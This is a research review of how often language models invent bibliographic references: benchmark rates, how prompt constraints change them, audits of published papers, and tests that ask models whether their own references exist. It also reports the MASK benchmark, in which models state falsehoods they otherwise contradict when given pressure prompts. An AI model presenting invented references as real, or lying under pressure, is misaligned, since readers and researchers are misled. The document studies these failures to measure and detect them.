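A model that rarely invents references can still get their details wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 gave verifiable references in 77.6% of its responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 76.6%. Opus 4.6 got the authors right in 78.7% of its verifiable references, but Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 28.7%. Across the models, a faulty author list typically had the correct first author followed by invented co-authors. These lists count as metadata errors, so the fabrication rate leaves out many invented details.

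Because the test ignores quotation errors, a model that cited the same famous article in every answer would have a fabrication rate of zero.

### Declining and the denominator

Claude Opus 4.8 has the lowest fabrication rate partly because it declined in 52.1% of its responses, saying that it couldn't supply reliable bibliographic information. It gave a reference in the other 47.9%. Its fabrication rate among the responses it answered is therefore

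10.2 / 47.9 = 21.3%.

The table makes the same calculation for the other 2026 models and for two from 2025.

| Model | Fabricated, % of all responses | Declined, % | Fabricated, % of answered responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.2 | 52.1 | 21.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0 | 2.6 | 13.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 14.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.5 | 0.3 | 18.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.7 | 14.9 | 38.4 |
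| Grok 4.3 | 40.2 | 0.2 | 40.3 |
| Mistral Small | 71.4 | 0.0 | 71.4 |

Changing the denominator moves Claude Opus 4.8 from first place to fourth. The rate across all responses shows how often a request ends in an invented reference, while the rate across only the answered ones is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust a reference the model has already given. Reports should give the share of declines with either rate, since a model that always declined would score 0% on the first.

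The references that Claude Opus 4.8 gave were slightly less reliable than those of Claude Opus 4.6, which almost never declined. This suggests that the newer model's refusals were not well targeted, since declining mainly where it would otherwise have invented something should have left it with unusually reliable references. But the comparison is weak, because the two models may recall different papers and Claude Opus 4.8 gave only 382 responses. A better test would require a model to give references for the passages it had declined, and count how many are real.

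### How instructions change the rate

Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, kept the questions the same and varied the instructions. They put 144 questions from six groups of academic fields, including software engineering, to four models without search. Each model had to write a short text with references under five conditions:

- **Baseline:** one paragraph with exactly five references.
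- **Time window:** the same task, but every reference must come from a stated range of years. All the ranges ended in 2025, and their median length was five years.
- **Survey:** an overview of several approaches, with eight references.
- **Non-disclosure:** the baseline task, plus an instruction not to claim access to memorized training documents.
- **Combined:** all three constraints together, with eight references.

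To classify the 17,443 references that resulted, Zhao, Tang and Qian used a weighted score,

s = 0.60t + 0.20a + 0.15y + 0.05v,

where t, a, y and v measure the agreement in title, authors, year and venue on a scale from 0 to 1. They labelled a reference "existing" at 0.85 or above, "fabricated" below 0.60 and "unresolved" in between. A reference with the right title, year and venue but entirely wrong authors scores 0.80 and is unresolved. Topaz and colleagues would count it as a real paper.

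The results for the two stronger models are below, in percent of references. The unresolved references make up the rest.

| Condition | Claude Sonnet: existing | Claude Sonnet: fabricated | GPT-4o: existing | GPT-4o: fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 38.1 | 15.7 | 23.5 | 28.1 |
| Time window | 11.9 | 34.7 | 1.9 | 45.1 |
| Survey | 47.5 | 16.1 | 20.3 | 30.2 |
| Non-disclosure | 34.9 | 16.5 | 17.5 | 31.7 |
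| Combined | 10.6 | 35.9 | 0.5 | 45.2 |

The time window caused most of the drop in references that matched real papers, even though the models almost always gave years inside it. Recent papers have had less time to appear in training text, and some may be newer than the training data. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern without a time window. In their study, 28% of the references that models dated to 2000 were invented, compared with 99% of those dated to 2025.

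The baseline and time-window prompts asked for exactly five references, so the higher rate reflects both the model's ignorance of recent papers and the instruction to give all five.

The non-disclosure instruction had a smaller effect. It imitates policies for commercial writing assistants and covers what the model may say about itself. It does not require the model to invent anything or to hide that a reference is invented. But references recalled from memory come from training, so the instruction discourages one truthful explanation of their origin.

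Under the non-disclosure instruction, the share of references that exist fell by 6.0 percentage points for GPT-4o (95% interval 0.1–11.9, just excluding zero). For Claude Sonnet, the change was within the range of chance. Some of the decline may come from the checking method, because models left out more DOIs under this instruction, which makes real papers harder to confirm.

All these rates are uncertain because many references were left unresolved. When Zhao, Tang and Qian checked 35 of the unresolved references by hand, they judged 16 to be fabricated and 4 to be real, and could not settle the other 15. If that sample is typical, Claude Sonnet's baseline fabrication rate is about 37% rather than 15.7%. Applying the same correction to all the rates does not change the direction of the constraints' effects.

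### Whether a request "induces" fabrication

In a control condition of the ten-model audit, each model explained each of 101 topics three times without giving references. None of the 3,030 responses contained a formal citation. The audit concludes that fabrication is induced by the prompt and is not intrinsic to the models.

The control can't support that conclusion, because its instructions told the models not to cite any papers, authors or references. The models followed those instructions and produced no citations in 3,030 responses. A test of whether models invent references spontaneously would need a prompt that neither requests nor forbids them. The tester would then need to calculate the fabrication rate using only the responses that contained a reference, since the others can't contain a fake one.

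The audit's main condition is more informative. Its prompt told the models to cite only papers they were confident existed, but also to list at least eight. Fabrication rates still ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, using the stricter matching threshold. GPT-5-mini gave noticeably fewer references per response than most of the other models. It may have put the instruction about confidence ahead of the requested number, but we can't tell from the counts.

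Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, compared stricter and looser citation instructions in 36 academic-style documents from four systems. Stricter requirements went with more invalid or inconsistent references, while systems without constraints more often made unsupported claims. The sample is small, and "invalid or inconsistent" covers more than nonexistent works. Still, the result suggests that fewer fabricated references don't prove greater honesty, because a model asked for fewer references may make its unsupported claims without them.

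### Real works counted as inventions

Some real works are missing from the indexes or hard to find there. In the ten-model audit, a second automated check found that about 10% of the references labelled as hallucinated were real. Counting them as real would lower the overall rate from 41.7% to about 37.5%, assuming all the references labelled as real did exist.

Xu and colleagues checked by hand 400 references that their tool had flagged as invented and found that 8 were false alarms. Four were sources other than papers, three were poorly indexed works and one came from outside the field. They also checked 400 references that the tool had accepted and found no inventions, so the true error rate among accepted references is probably below about 3/400, or 0.75%.

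The same tool did much worse on published papers. It flagged 2,530 references, but people who searched for them found that 1,301 (51%) were valid. Another 490 pointed to websites and other non-academic sources.

Much of the difference comes from how common invented references are in the material. Suppose a tool catches every invented reference and wrongly flags one real reference in 1,000. If half of 10,000 references are invented, it flags 5,000 invented references and 5 real ones. If only 3 of the 10,000 are invented, it flags those 3 and about 10 real ones. We therefore can't assume that a tool will be as accurate on published papers as it is on model output.

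Searching more indexes reduces the number of real references wrongly flagged as invented. Topaz and colleagues recovered 548 real works from outside biomedicine through OpenAlex, many of which a search of PubMed alone would probably have missed. A tester should also check a random sample of the flagged references by hand and report how many are real.

### The same model in different tests

The next table gives the percentage of fabricated references for five of the models that appear in more than one of these studies. The biomedical figures come from Topaz and colleagues and use all responses as the denominator. The computer-science figures are Xu and colleagues' offline rates, and the last column comes from the ten-model audit with its stricter threshold.

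| Model | Biomedical passages | Computer-science topics | Four academic fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 43.9 | 14.7 | 28.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 48.1 | 44.2 | 33.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 81.4 | not tested | 49.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 83.4 | not tested | 45.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.7 | not tested | 56.8 |

Studies report three very different rates of invented references for DeepSeek-V3.1, and no single one is its true rate. The studies differ in subject, prompt, number of references and matching rule, so comparing them can't show why the rates differ.

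Even the ranking of models can change between tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated far less than Llama 4 Scout on the biomedical passages but more in the ten-model audit. The choice of threshold doesn't explain the reversal, because Claude Haiku 4.5 still did worse in the audit under the looser threshold, at 22.8% against 18.0%. Differences in how often the models declined to answer explain only a little of it, because Claude Haiku 4.5 also fabricated far less on the biomedical passages when declined responses are excluded. Anyone using fabrication rates to choose between models should compare them on the same passages, with the same prompt and matching rule, and preferably in the subject where they will be used.

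## Invented references in published work compared with human error

Before publishing, authors can check, correct or delete references that a model suggests, so tests of models alone don't show how many invented references reach print. Zhao and colleagues tried to find out by auditing 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Nobody can check that many by hand, and an automated search always misses some real works. They therefore measured how often their search failed before language models came into wide use and attributed the later rise in failures to fabrication, without trying to classify any single reference.

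### Estimating fabrication from a rise in failed searches

Three of the four collections hold preprints, which authors post before peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law). The fourth is a random 10% sample of recent journal articles in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. All the papers date from 2020 to 2025.

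Zhao, Wang and colleagues describe the three stages of the search in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They excluded references without a title, 18.2% of the total, and looked up the rest in a combined copy of two open catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. A title matched if, for example, it differed from a catalogued one by no more than three single-character edits. This stage found 95.1% of the references. GPT-4o-mini then removed news articles, government reports and other non-academic items, and re-extracted titles that the software had cut in the wrong place, which left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, they searched Google Scholar and accepted a reference if the work itself appeared there or if at least three records cited it.

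That last rule keeps the audit from flagging real works that the catalogues lack, but it also makes the audit miss invented works that enough papers have cited. For example, it would miss the Van der Geer paper, a publisher's formatting example that hundreds of articles cite.

Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the references that stayed unmatched were mostly formatting debris and works that the main databases don't index. Their share held roughly steady. To measure the change since then, Zhao and colleagues fitted the regression

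U = α + ε_t + γ_v + η,

where U is 1 for an unmatched reference and 0 for a matched one, α is a constant and η is random error. The term γ_v allows for the journal or other venue that the reference names. Some journals are always hard to find in the databases, and authors might simply have begun to cite them more. The quantity of interest is ε_t, the extra chance that a reference from month t goes unmatched, compared with November 2022.

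The first two columns of figures below are for August 2025. The last two give the percentage-point change in the share of papers lightly or heavily affected over the whole study period.

| Collection | Excess unmatched, % of references | Estimated invented references in the month | Rise in papers with up to 10% unmatched | Rise in papers with 50% or more unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39 | 3,353 | 3.6 | 0.10 |
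| bioRxiv | 0.21 | 478 | 1.5 | 0.17 |
| SSRN | 1.91 | 767 | 7.4 | 2.0 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27 | 8,140 | 1.4 | 0.02 |

In PubMed Central, the excess is about one reference in 370. SSRN's rate is much higher, at 1.91%, but it is based on the least data. At that rate, 767 invented references implies only about 40,000 references in total that month.

Zhao and colleagues conclude from the last two columns that invented references are spread across many papers, each with a small proportion of them, rather than concentrated in a few. We'd expect this pattern if authors accept a model's suggestions without checking each one. The figures for arXiv and PubMed Central support this conclusion, but those for SSRN are less clear. If SSRN papers have reference lists of similar length, the heavily affected papers add at least 2.0 × 0.5 = 1.0 unmatched references per 100, while the lightly affected ones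 add at most 7.4 × 0.1 = 0.74. Most of the affected SSRN papers are lightly affected, but most of the additional unmatched references may well be in the others.

### What the annual estimate assumes

Zhao and colleagues estimated the number of invented references in 2025 by multiplying each month's excess rate by that month's number of references. They then fitted an exponential curve to the monthly counts to project the last months of the year. Their estimated total for the four collections is 146,932 invented references. The count for PubMed Central implies about 3 million references a month, roughly ten times the number in the sample, so it must cover the whole archive.

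The assumption about the baseline is a much larger risk than the projection. The method counts every failed search above the November 2022 level as an invented reference. The estimate would be too high if reference lists became harder for software to read after 2022, or if authors in the same venues began to cite more unindexed work.

There is a partial check on this. If u is the baseline rate of failed searches, the share of unmatched references that are invented should be

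p = ε/(ε + u).

With a baseline of 0.10% and an excess of 0.27%, for instance, the predicted share p would be 0.27/0.37, or 73%. Eight students searched the web for 100 unmatched references from each collection, all from the third quarter of 2025, and judged which works did not exist. The predicted share fell inside the 95% interval of the hand count in all four collections. With only 100 references, the interval can span nearly 20 percentage points, so the check can rule out only a large error.

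Other choices lower the estimate. The matching rules are lenient, and the PubMed Central analysis drops references to any venue that appeared fewer than ten times before 2023. That removes many obscure foreign journals and any journal a model made up.

The evidence linking the excess to language models is also statistical, so it doesn't show where any particular reference came from. Across arXiv's subfields, the excess rises with the estimated use of AI in writing abstracts (r = 0.44), and the same pattern holds across individual papers. The steepest growth began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT appeared. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the delay reflects the later arrival of AI search and research assistants, which gather citations automatically.

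### The *Lancet* audit

Maxim Topaz, who also led the test of 26 models, published an audit of PubMed Central in *The Lancet* in May 2026. It covers 2.47 million papers from January 2023 to February 2026. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) reports 125.6 million references, of which Topaz's group checked the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier.

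The group compared each reference with the record its identifier led to. If a mismatch remained after several filters, they searched four indexes for the title. They classed the reference as fabricated if no index had the title and as a reference error if the work existed under another identifier. CIDRAP reports that they found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Most of the affected papers (2,564) had only one or two.

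The papers had about 39 checked references each, so the late 2025 rate of 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers is about 0.013% of references. Zhao and colleagues found an excess about twenty times as large in the same archive.

Much of the gap probably comes from what each method can detect. The *Lancet* audit missed any invented reference without a PubMed identifier, and Topaz's group estimated that 91% of their flags were correct but did not estimate how many inventions they missed. Their count works best as a minimum and as a record of the trend. The excess method can detect inventions in any format, but its estimate depends on the baseline.

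Topaz's group did not establish a cause either. Besides careless use of AI, they mention deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts) as possible causes. In one surgical journal, 11 papers from 2025 shared the same two core authors and contained 15 fabricated references in total. Their subjects ranged from gene-editing diagnostics to gut bacteria. This looks more like organised fraud than a researcher trusting a chatbot.

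### Conference audits and their definitions

Audits of conferences usually report the share of papers affected, and several count some references to real works as invented. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined 17,842 papers from three conferences on language processing. They checked by hand every paper that their software flagged, stopping at the first invented reference in each. They found 20 affected papers in 2024 (0.28%) and 275 in 2025 (2.59%). They counted a reference as invented if they could find no such work, or if they found a similar paper but at least two key details, such as authors and venue, were wrong. Their software mainly checked references that named one of these conferences or arXiv, so they regard the result as a lower bound.

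*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, shows how broad such definitions can be. One of its 30 "hallucinated" references has the title and venue of a real paper, but every author is wrong and the page number is impossible. A checker who searched only for the title would find the paper and classify the reference as a metadata error.

Two audits of the same year of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, differ widely in their estimates of invented citations. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, report at least 100 in 4,841 papers. GPTZero sells detection software. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, estimate that roughly one NeurIPS paper in twenty has two or more invented references. At that rate, about 240 of the 4,841 papers would contain at least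 480 invented references in total.

Russinovich and his co-authors also count real works with badly wrong author lists, which explains some of the difference. False alarms may explain more. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested RefChecker, the tool behind the higher estimate, on 104 references they had verified by hand. It flagged 32 of the 33 faulty references, but also 36 of the 71 sound ones. Their test used only three documents, and trouble reading PDF files caused some of the errors in the tools they compared, so RefChecker's false-alarm rate on conference papers could be much lower.

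The rate is much lower when only nonexistent works are counted. Xu and colleagues took 2.2 million citations from AI and security papers of 2020–2025, and people confirmed 739 as invalid after removing false alarms and non-academic sources. These made up 0.03% of the citations but appeared in 1.07% of the papers. Counting affected papers gives a higher rate than counting references because each paper has dozens of references, any of which could be invalid.

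### Human, model and published rates side by side

The table sets out the closest available figures for each kind of fault.

| Fault | People, before language models | Models answering from memory | Papers published since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata error | Simkin and Roychowdhury: wrong volume, page or year in about 5% of citations to twelve famous papers | Topaz and colleagues: among verifiable references, wrong year in 4.2%, wrong journal in 2.9%, wrong author list in 48.3% | No comparable rate |
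| Quotation error | Baethge and Jergas: 16.9% of quotations in medicine | Not measured in the tests of invention | No comparable rate |
| Nonexistent work | No reliable rate | Topaz and colleagues: 55.4% of responses, from 10.2% to 98.4% depending on the model | Zhao and colleagues: 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, above the 2022 level |

Models get the year and journal wrong about as rarely as people misprint a citation, at least when they name a real paper and supply an identifier that leads to it. They do worse than people on author lists. A person copying a reference may misspell a co-author's name but seldom replaces all the authors. The human error figure excludes author names, however, so the table can't show how large the difference is.

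The 16.9% and 0.27% figures measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that people are sixty times less reliable than AI. The 16.9% is the share of quotations that raters judged wrong after reading a real source. The 0.27% is the increase over the 2022 level in the share of references whose titles a search couldn't find, regardless of what they were cited for.

A published paper's reference list can contain human misreadings, quotation errors that a model introduced, and invented works. Zhao and colleagues expect that citing real sources for claims they don't contain is more common than citing invented works, and harder to detect.

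An invented reference harms readers differently from a misquotation because it is harder to disprove. A reader can catch a misquotation by opening the source, but may search for an invented work for an hour and still not know whether it does not exist or is just obscure.

### Why published rates are lower than model rates

The simplest explanation is that most references in published papers don't come from a model's memory. Topaz and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers from the end of 2025 show signs of AI-assisted writing, but a model used to polish sentences doesn't have to supply any sources. Models that do supply sources often have access to search, which the tests switched off.

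Let m be the share of references that authors take from a model's memory, f the model's fabrication rate, and c the share of inventions that somebody removes before publication. The published rate is then

m × f × (1 − c).

Suppose 20% of the references a model supplies are invented. A published rate of 0.27% would fit authors who take 1.35% of their references from a model and remove none of the invented ones. It would also fit authors who take 13.5% from a model and remove nine in ten of the invented ones. The published rate alone can't distinguish careful authors from authors who rarely ask a model for sources.

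An invented reference in a published paper is even weaker evidence about the model's honesty. The model may have warned the author to check the reference, and the warning would not appear in the reference list. The author may also have believed the reference was real. Topaz told 林 (2026), in the Chinese news article *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he became interested in the subject when a chatbot added an invented reference to a commentary it was polishing for him. He had checked the citations and missed it, and a journal editor caught it.

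### What moderators and journals let through

arXiv's moderators screen submissions without reviewing them in full, and they may never look at the reference list. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 submissions that the moderators had rejected since January 2022. By August 2025, the estimated rate of invented references in rejected submissions had reached 2.2%, several times the rate in accepted ones. But arXiv accepts far more papers than it rejects, and an estimated 78.8% of the invented references passed moderation. The moderators probably stopped most of the others by rejecting papers that were poor in more obvious ways.

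Peer review removes few invented references from papers that journals accept. Of the bioRxiv preprints in the audit, 9,245 had at least one unmatched reference. By December 2025, 3,992 of these had been published in journals or proceedings, and Zhao and colleagues could compare 2,241 with an openly licensed version in PubMed Central. An estimated 85.3% of the invented references in those 2,241 preprints remained in the published versions.

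The comparison leaves out preprints that no journal had published, including any that editors rejected because of their references. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 over fake references. Joe Shockman of Grounded AI says his company's tool flags about ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in publications. Journals may therefore stop many invented references by rejecting whole papers, but seldom remove them from the papers they accept.

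A journal's prestige offers only limited protection against invented references. Zhao and colleagues found clearly higher rates in the lowest-impact tenth of PubMed Central journals and lower rates in the top tenth, but no steady trend in between. Corrections after publication are rare. Topaz told 林 that at the time of the *Lancet* audit, 98.4% of the papers with fabricated references had not been corrected or retracted.

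### How inventions spread

People who copy a reference also copy its misprints, but models mostly invent new references. In the 50 passages from Topaz and colleagues that had contained a fabricated reference when published, the titles that models gave had a mean similarity of only 0.34 to the published fabrications, on a scale from 0 to 1. Even unrelated titles score above zero on this scale because they share many letters. The identifiers matched in 0.1% of cases.

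Models do repeat themselves in other ways. Ben Williamson, who studies education and technology, found a citation to a paper he had never written, "Education governance and datafication", in a manuscript sent to a journal he edits. In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026), he recounts that a web search turned up the same title with a different journal and with Nelli Piattoeva as co-author. The two have written together, but not this paper. The Google Scholar stub with 43 citations that Aaron Tay examined is attributed to the same pair. *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, in Digital Humanities Now, summarises a later analysis that describes such references as predictable combinations of real authors, journals, dates and keywords.

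Models also repeat the names of people they invent. *The Ghost Couple* (2026) traces names that particular model families tend to use when they make up a person, such as Marcus Chen for Claude and Aris Thorne for Gemini. A search of ResearchGate, a site where researchers share papers, found 436 publication records under such names with no traceable person behind them. The names appear as authors of uploaded documents rather than in reference lists, but the records show that separate users can receive the same invented name.

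Simkin and Roychowdhury treat a repeated misprint as a sign of copying. This reasoning is weaker for invented references, because two authors who ask the same model about the same subject might well get the same invented title. To show that one copied from the other, we'd need further evidence, such as an identical formatting mistake or a run of neighbouring references in the same order.

People can spread a model's invented references by copying them. Tay summarises a survey by Xu and colleagues in which 41.5% of 97 researchers said they paste ready-made reference records without checking them. Sakai and colleagues warn that Google Scholar and reference managers may already contain invented entries, so authors can cite them without using a model.

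Zhao and colleagues found a steep rise since 2024 in references that match no publication in the databases they checked but already appear in Google Scholar because other papers cite them. Some may be real works missing from those databases, but that would not easily explain such a sudden rise. This rise is the best evidence so far that invented references are entering the tools people use to check references.

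There is much less evidence that models then learn these invented references. Models often train on the same open-access papers, and both Zhao and colleagues and Xu and colleagues warn that future models could reproduce them, but neither group tested this. The low overlap in the 50 passages gives no sign of it so far. But many of those models probably finished training before the fabrications were published, and a reference that only one paper cites would be hard for any model to memorise.

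## Asking the model whether its reference is real

Unlike a published reference list, a model can be asked whether a reference it supplied is real. Agrawal and colleagues introduced this method for references in 2023, in work published in 2024, and most later tests are variations on it. Models are fairly good at telling their inventions from real works when asked, but it is much harder to show that they could tell while they were writing.

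### Direct and indirect questions

Agrawal and colleagues drew 200 topics at random from a standard classification of computer science. They asked six models for the titles of five existing references on each topic, which gave 1,000 titles per model. They labelled a title invented if a web search for its exact wording returned nothing. By that measure, GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles, and the other five models between 59.6% and 76.7%.

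They then asked each model, without search access, about the titles it had generated. The direct question was whether the work exists. They asked it ten times and used the share of "yes" answers as the score. One wording asked only that question, a second added that a language model had produced the reference, and a third also showed other references for comparison.

For the indirect question, Agrawal and colleagues asked the model who wrote the work, using three separate sessions so that no answer could influence the next. The same model then estimated the overlap between each pair of author lists, from 0 to 100%. The average overlap was the score, and a reply that named no authors counted as zero. The idea comes from police interviews, where detectives question witnesses separately and compare their accounts. For the title "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey", the model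 named Mark Braverman and three co-authors in one session and Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai in another, so the two lists had no name in common.

For GPT-4, the plain direct question reached an AUC of 0.887 and the indirect question 0.878. Averaging the direct and indirect scores worked best for every model. The indirect question did better than the direct ones for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model. Neither worked well for the three weakest models.

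Agrawal and colleagues also list the indirect scores of 60 random GPT-4 titles, half labelled invented and half real. Of the 30 invented titles, 26 scored 0, and 19 of the 30 real ones scored 1. If every real title is paired with every invented one, the real title scores higher in 829 of the 900 pairs, counting ties as half, which gives an AUC of 0.92 for this small sample. Rejecting every title that scored below 0.3 would catch 27 of the invented titles but also reject five real ones, including "Deep Learning for Computer Vision: A Brief Review", which scored 0.08.

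### Where the questions fail

GPT-4 invented the title "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making". In all three sessions it named as its authors Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, who wrote a real textbook called *Introduction to Operations Research*. For the invented "Exploratory Data Analysis and the Role of Visualization", it named John Tukey, who wrote the classic *Exploratory Data Analysis*, in two of the three sessions. Consistent answers can therefore mean either that the model has stored the record or that the title resembles a famous one.

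The direct question has a similar weakness, since models tend to accept titles that sound like ordinary surveys or book chapters. The indirect question also rejects some real works, because a model can reproduce a title without having stored its authors.

Agrawal and colleagues suggest adding questions about the year or the venue. The year looks like a poor choice, because if the model gives a year typical of the topic, as Niimi suspects, separate sessions could agree on the year of a paper that doesn't exist.

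A tester can also repeat the original request instead of asking follow-up questions. Naser (2026) ran each prompt three times in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, the audit of ten commercial models discussed earlier. References that appeared in at least two runs were real 88.9% of the time. Xu and colleagues also found that models repeated real references across runs much more often than invented ones. Like agreement about authors, repetition doesn't prove that a reference is real, because a model can repeat a plausible invention.

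### Results for newer models

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) is the closest thing to a repetition on recent models. The researchers showed twelve models one reference at a time, without search, and asked them to judge each one. The table gives the results for six of the models.

| Model | Faulty references flagged, % | Real references flagged, % |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6 | 5.0 |
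| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6 | 15.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6 | 16.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7 | 22.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7 | 41.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1 | 70.2 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 flag almost the same share of faulty references. But DeepSeek-V3.2 also flags most of the real ones, so its flags are weak evidence that a reference is faulty.

These figures don't show how well a model recognises references it invented itself. Kim and colleagues made most of the faulty references by altering real records or by having a language model write fictitious ones. Some cite real papers but give the wrong venue or authors, which are metadata errors. Almost every model did worst on references with another paper's authors and titles that differed from a real one by a word or two.

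The rate of false flags also depends on the wording of the question, the paper's publication date and the date of the test. In a smaller test with four models, changing only the wording changed a model's rate by 10 to 37 percentage points but barely affected the models' ranking. On papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1's rate rose from 41.1% to 75.9%. Kim and colleagues say the older models flag everything unfamiliar among such papers. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 7.2% of the real references in May 2026 and 15.4% in September. A tester should therefore question a model soon after it has produced the references, before its provider changes anything.

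Xu and colleagues got far worse results from 13 models from 2024 and 2025. They showed each model 50 valid and 50 invalid references from published papers, with search switched on. On average the models judged 38% correctly, while guessing would give 50%. Only Baidu's ERNIE beat chance, at 56%, by rejecting all the invalid references and 44 of the valid ones. Ignorance alone doesn't explain scores below chance. The search may have misled the models, since Kim and colleagues saw models with database access reject real papers as soon as one database lacked them. Either way, because the models could search, the test is weak evidence of what they could recognise from memory.

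### Whether the model could tell while writing

Agrawal and colleagues argue from their AUCs that if a model can identify references it invented, the fault may lie in how it generates text rather than in what it has learned. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* also interprets their result as a sign that the model contains enough information to avoid inventing the reference but doesn't use it.

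The experiment shows that the same model can provide useful information when asked a different question, but not that this information was available when the model wrote the reference.

When the model is later asked whether its reference is real, the question contains the finished title. The model had no complete title to assess while it was writing one piece by piece. People have a similar experience when they can't recall a name but can tell that a suggested one is wrong. This excuses only the title, however. After writing it, the model still has to produce the authors, journal and year, and it could stop or add a warning.

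The indirect score also combines answers from three separate sessions, each run without access to the others. Only the tester had all three answers, so only the tester could see the disagreement between Braverman's group and Gelles's group. The model may have had a similar uncertainty within a single session, but finding it requires evidence from the model's internal activations.

The wording of an invented reference can also help identify it as fake. Naser trained a small classifier on only the text of each reference. It reached an AUC of 0.876, and 0.834 on references from models it had not seen in training. Those references and labels differ from Agrawal's, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they show that a score close to GPT-4's is possible without any record of which works exist. Many invented titles sound generic, such as "Cryptography and Secure E-Commerce Transactions: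 Methods, Frameworks, and Best Practices", and GPT-4 may have rejected some of them for that reason.

A simple control is to ask a different model the same questions. If it rejects the fabricated references just as often, both models are probably relying on features of the text or on what they learned from similar data. It would then be wrong to attribute the first model's rejections to private knowledge of what it had made up.

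If a model says, when questioned, that some of its references don't exist, the tester can get better evidence by repeating the original request with permission to leave entries blank. If the model then omits those references and keeps the others, it could evidently use that information while writing. If it leaves out real and invented references alike, the permission has only made it answer less often.

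### Comparing a pressured answer with a neutral one

The MASK benchmark from Ren and colleagues makes this kind of comparison systematically. Each of its 1,500 examples starts from a question with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to say something false about it, while other prompts ask about the same fact neutrally.

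Ren and colleagues ask the neutral question three times. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two questions about related details. They use another language model to record which answer each reply gives. If the tested model gives a consistent answer to the neutral questions but contradicts it under pressure, they count that as a lie. They record evasive answers separately.

Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. All three are old models now. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60), so honesty is worth measuring separately from accuracy.

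The method has some measurement error. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automated result on 86.4% of them. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards, in a way meant to remove the pressure, whether its earlier answer had been true. Its replies matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases.

For references, the order of work has to change. The MASK testers wrote their propositions in advance, but nobody can ask about an invented reference until the model has invented it. An adapted test could run as follows:

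1. Request references on each topic in two separate sessions. In one, demand exactly ten and forbid comments. In the other, allow the model to give fewer or to mark doubtful ones. In both, make clear that the user will rely on the references.
2. Search the indexes and classify each reference as real or fabricated under a stated matching rule.
3. Open new sessions and ask whether each work exists, without revealing where the reference came from. Ask in some sessions whether it is real and in others whether it is invented, because a model that tends to say yes would otherwise accept everything. Ask separately who wrote it.
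4. Put the same questions about real works that are about as well known as the topic's typical papers.
5. Record whether the model consistently accepts the reference, consistently disowns it, or gives no consistent answer.
6. Count a contradiction only if the model presented the reference as real and consistently disowned it afterwards.

Comparing requests that demand ten references with requests that allow fewer is the most informative part of the test. If references that the model later labels as not real appear mostly when it must give ten, the demand has changed what the model presents as real. If they are equally common when it can give fewer, the demand is a poor explanation for them.

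Ren and colleagues also avoid prompts that might change the model's belief, such as ones that announce new evidence. Asking for "the well-known 2019 study" of some effect would be a similar mistake, because the wording implies that the study exists and the model may take the user's word for it.

### Errors with and without the knowledge

A contradiction is easier to interpret if the tester also knows whether the model could have given a correct reference. Simhi and colleagues developed a similar check for short factual questions. They asked each question six times, once taking the model's most likely answer and five times with some randomness. They counted the model as knowing the answer if it was right all six times and as not knowing it if it was never right, and they set aside the cases in between.

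They then asked the questions again in altered settings. In the mildest, they told the model to be factual and precise, and in the harshest, they first showed it several wrong answers to other questions. Three small open models gave wrong answers to 4% to 24% of the questions they had previously answered correctly every time. In the mildest setting, for example, Llama 3.1 changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

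When Simhi and colleagues told the models to answer factually regardless of any problems in the text, the models corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors they had made despite knowing the answer, depending on the model and setting. They corrected at most 3.2% of the errors they had made without knowing the answer, since an instruction can't supply a fact that the model never learned.

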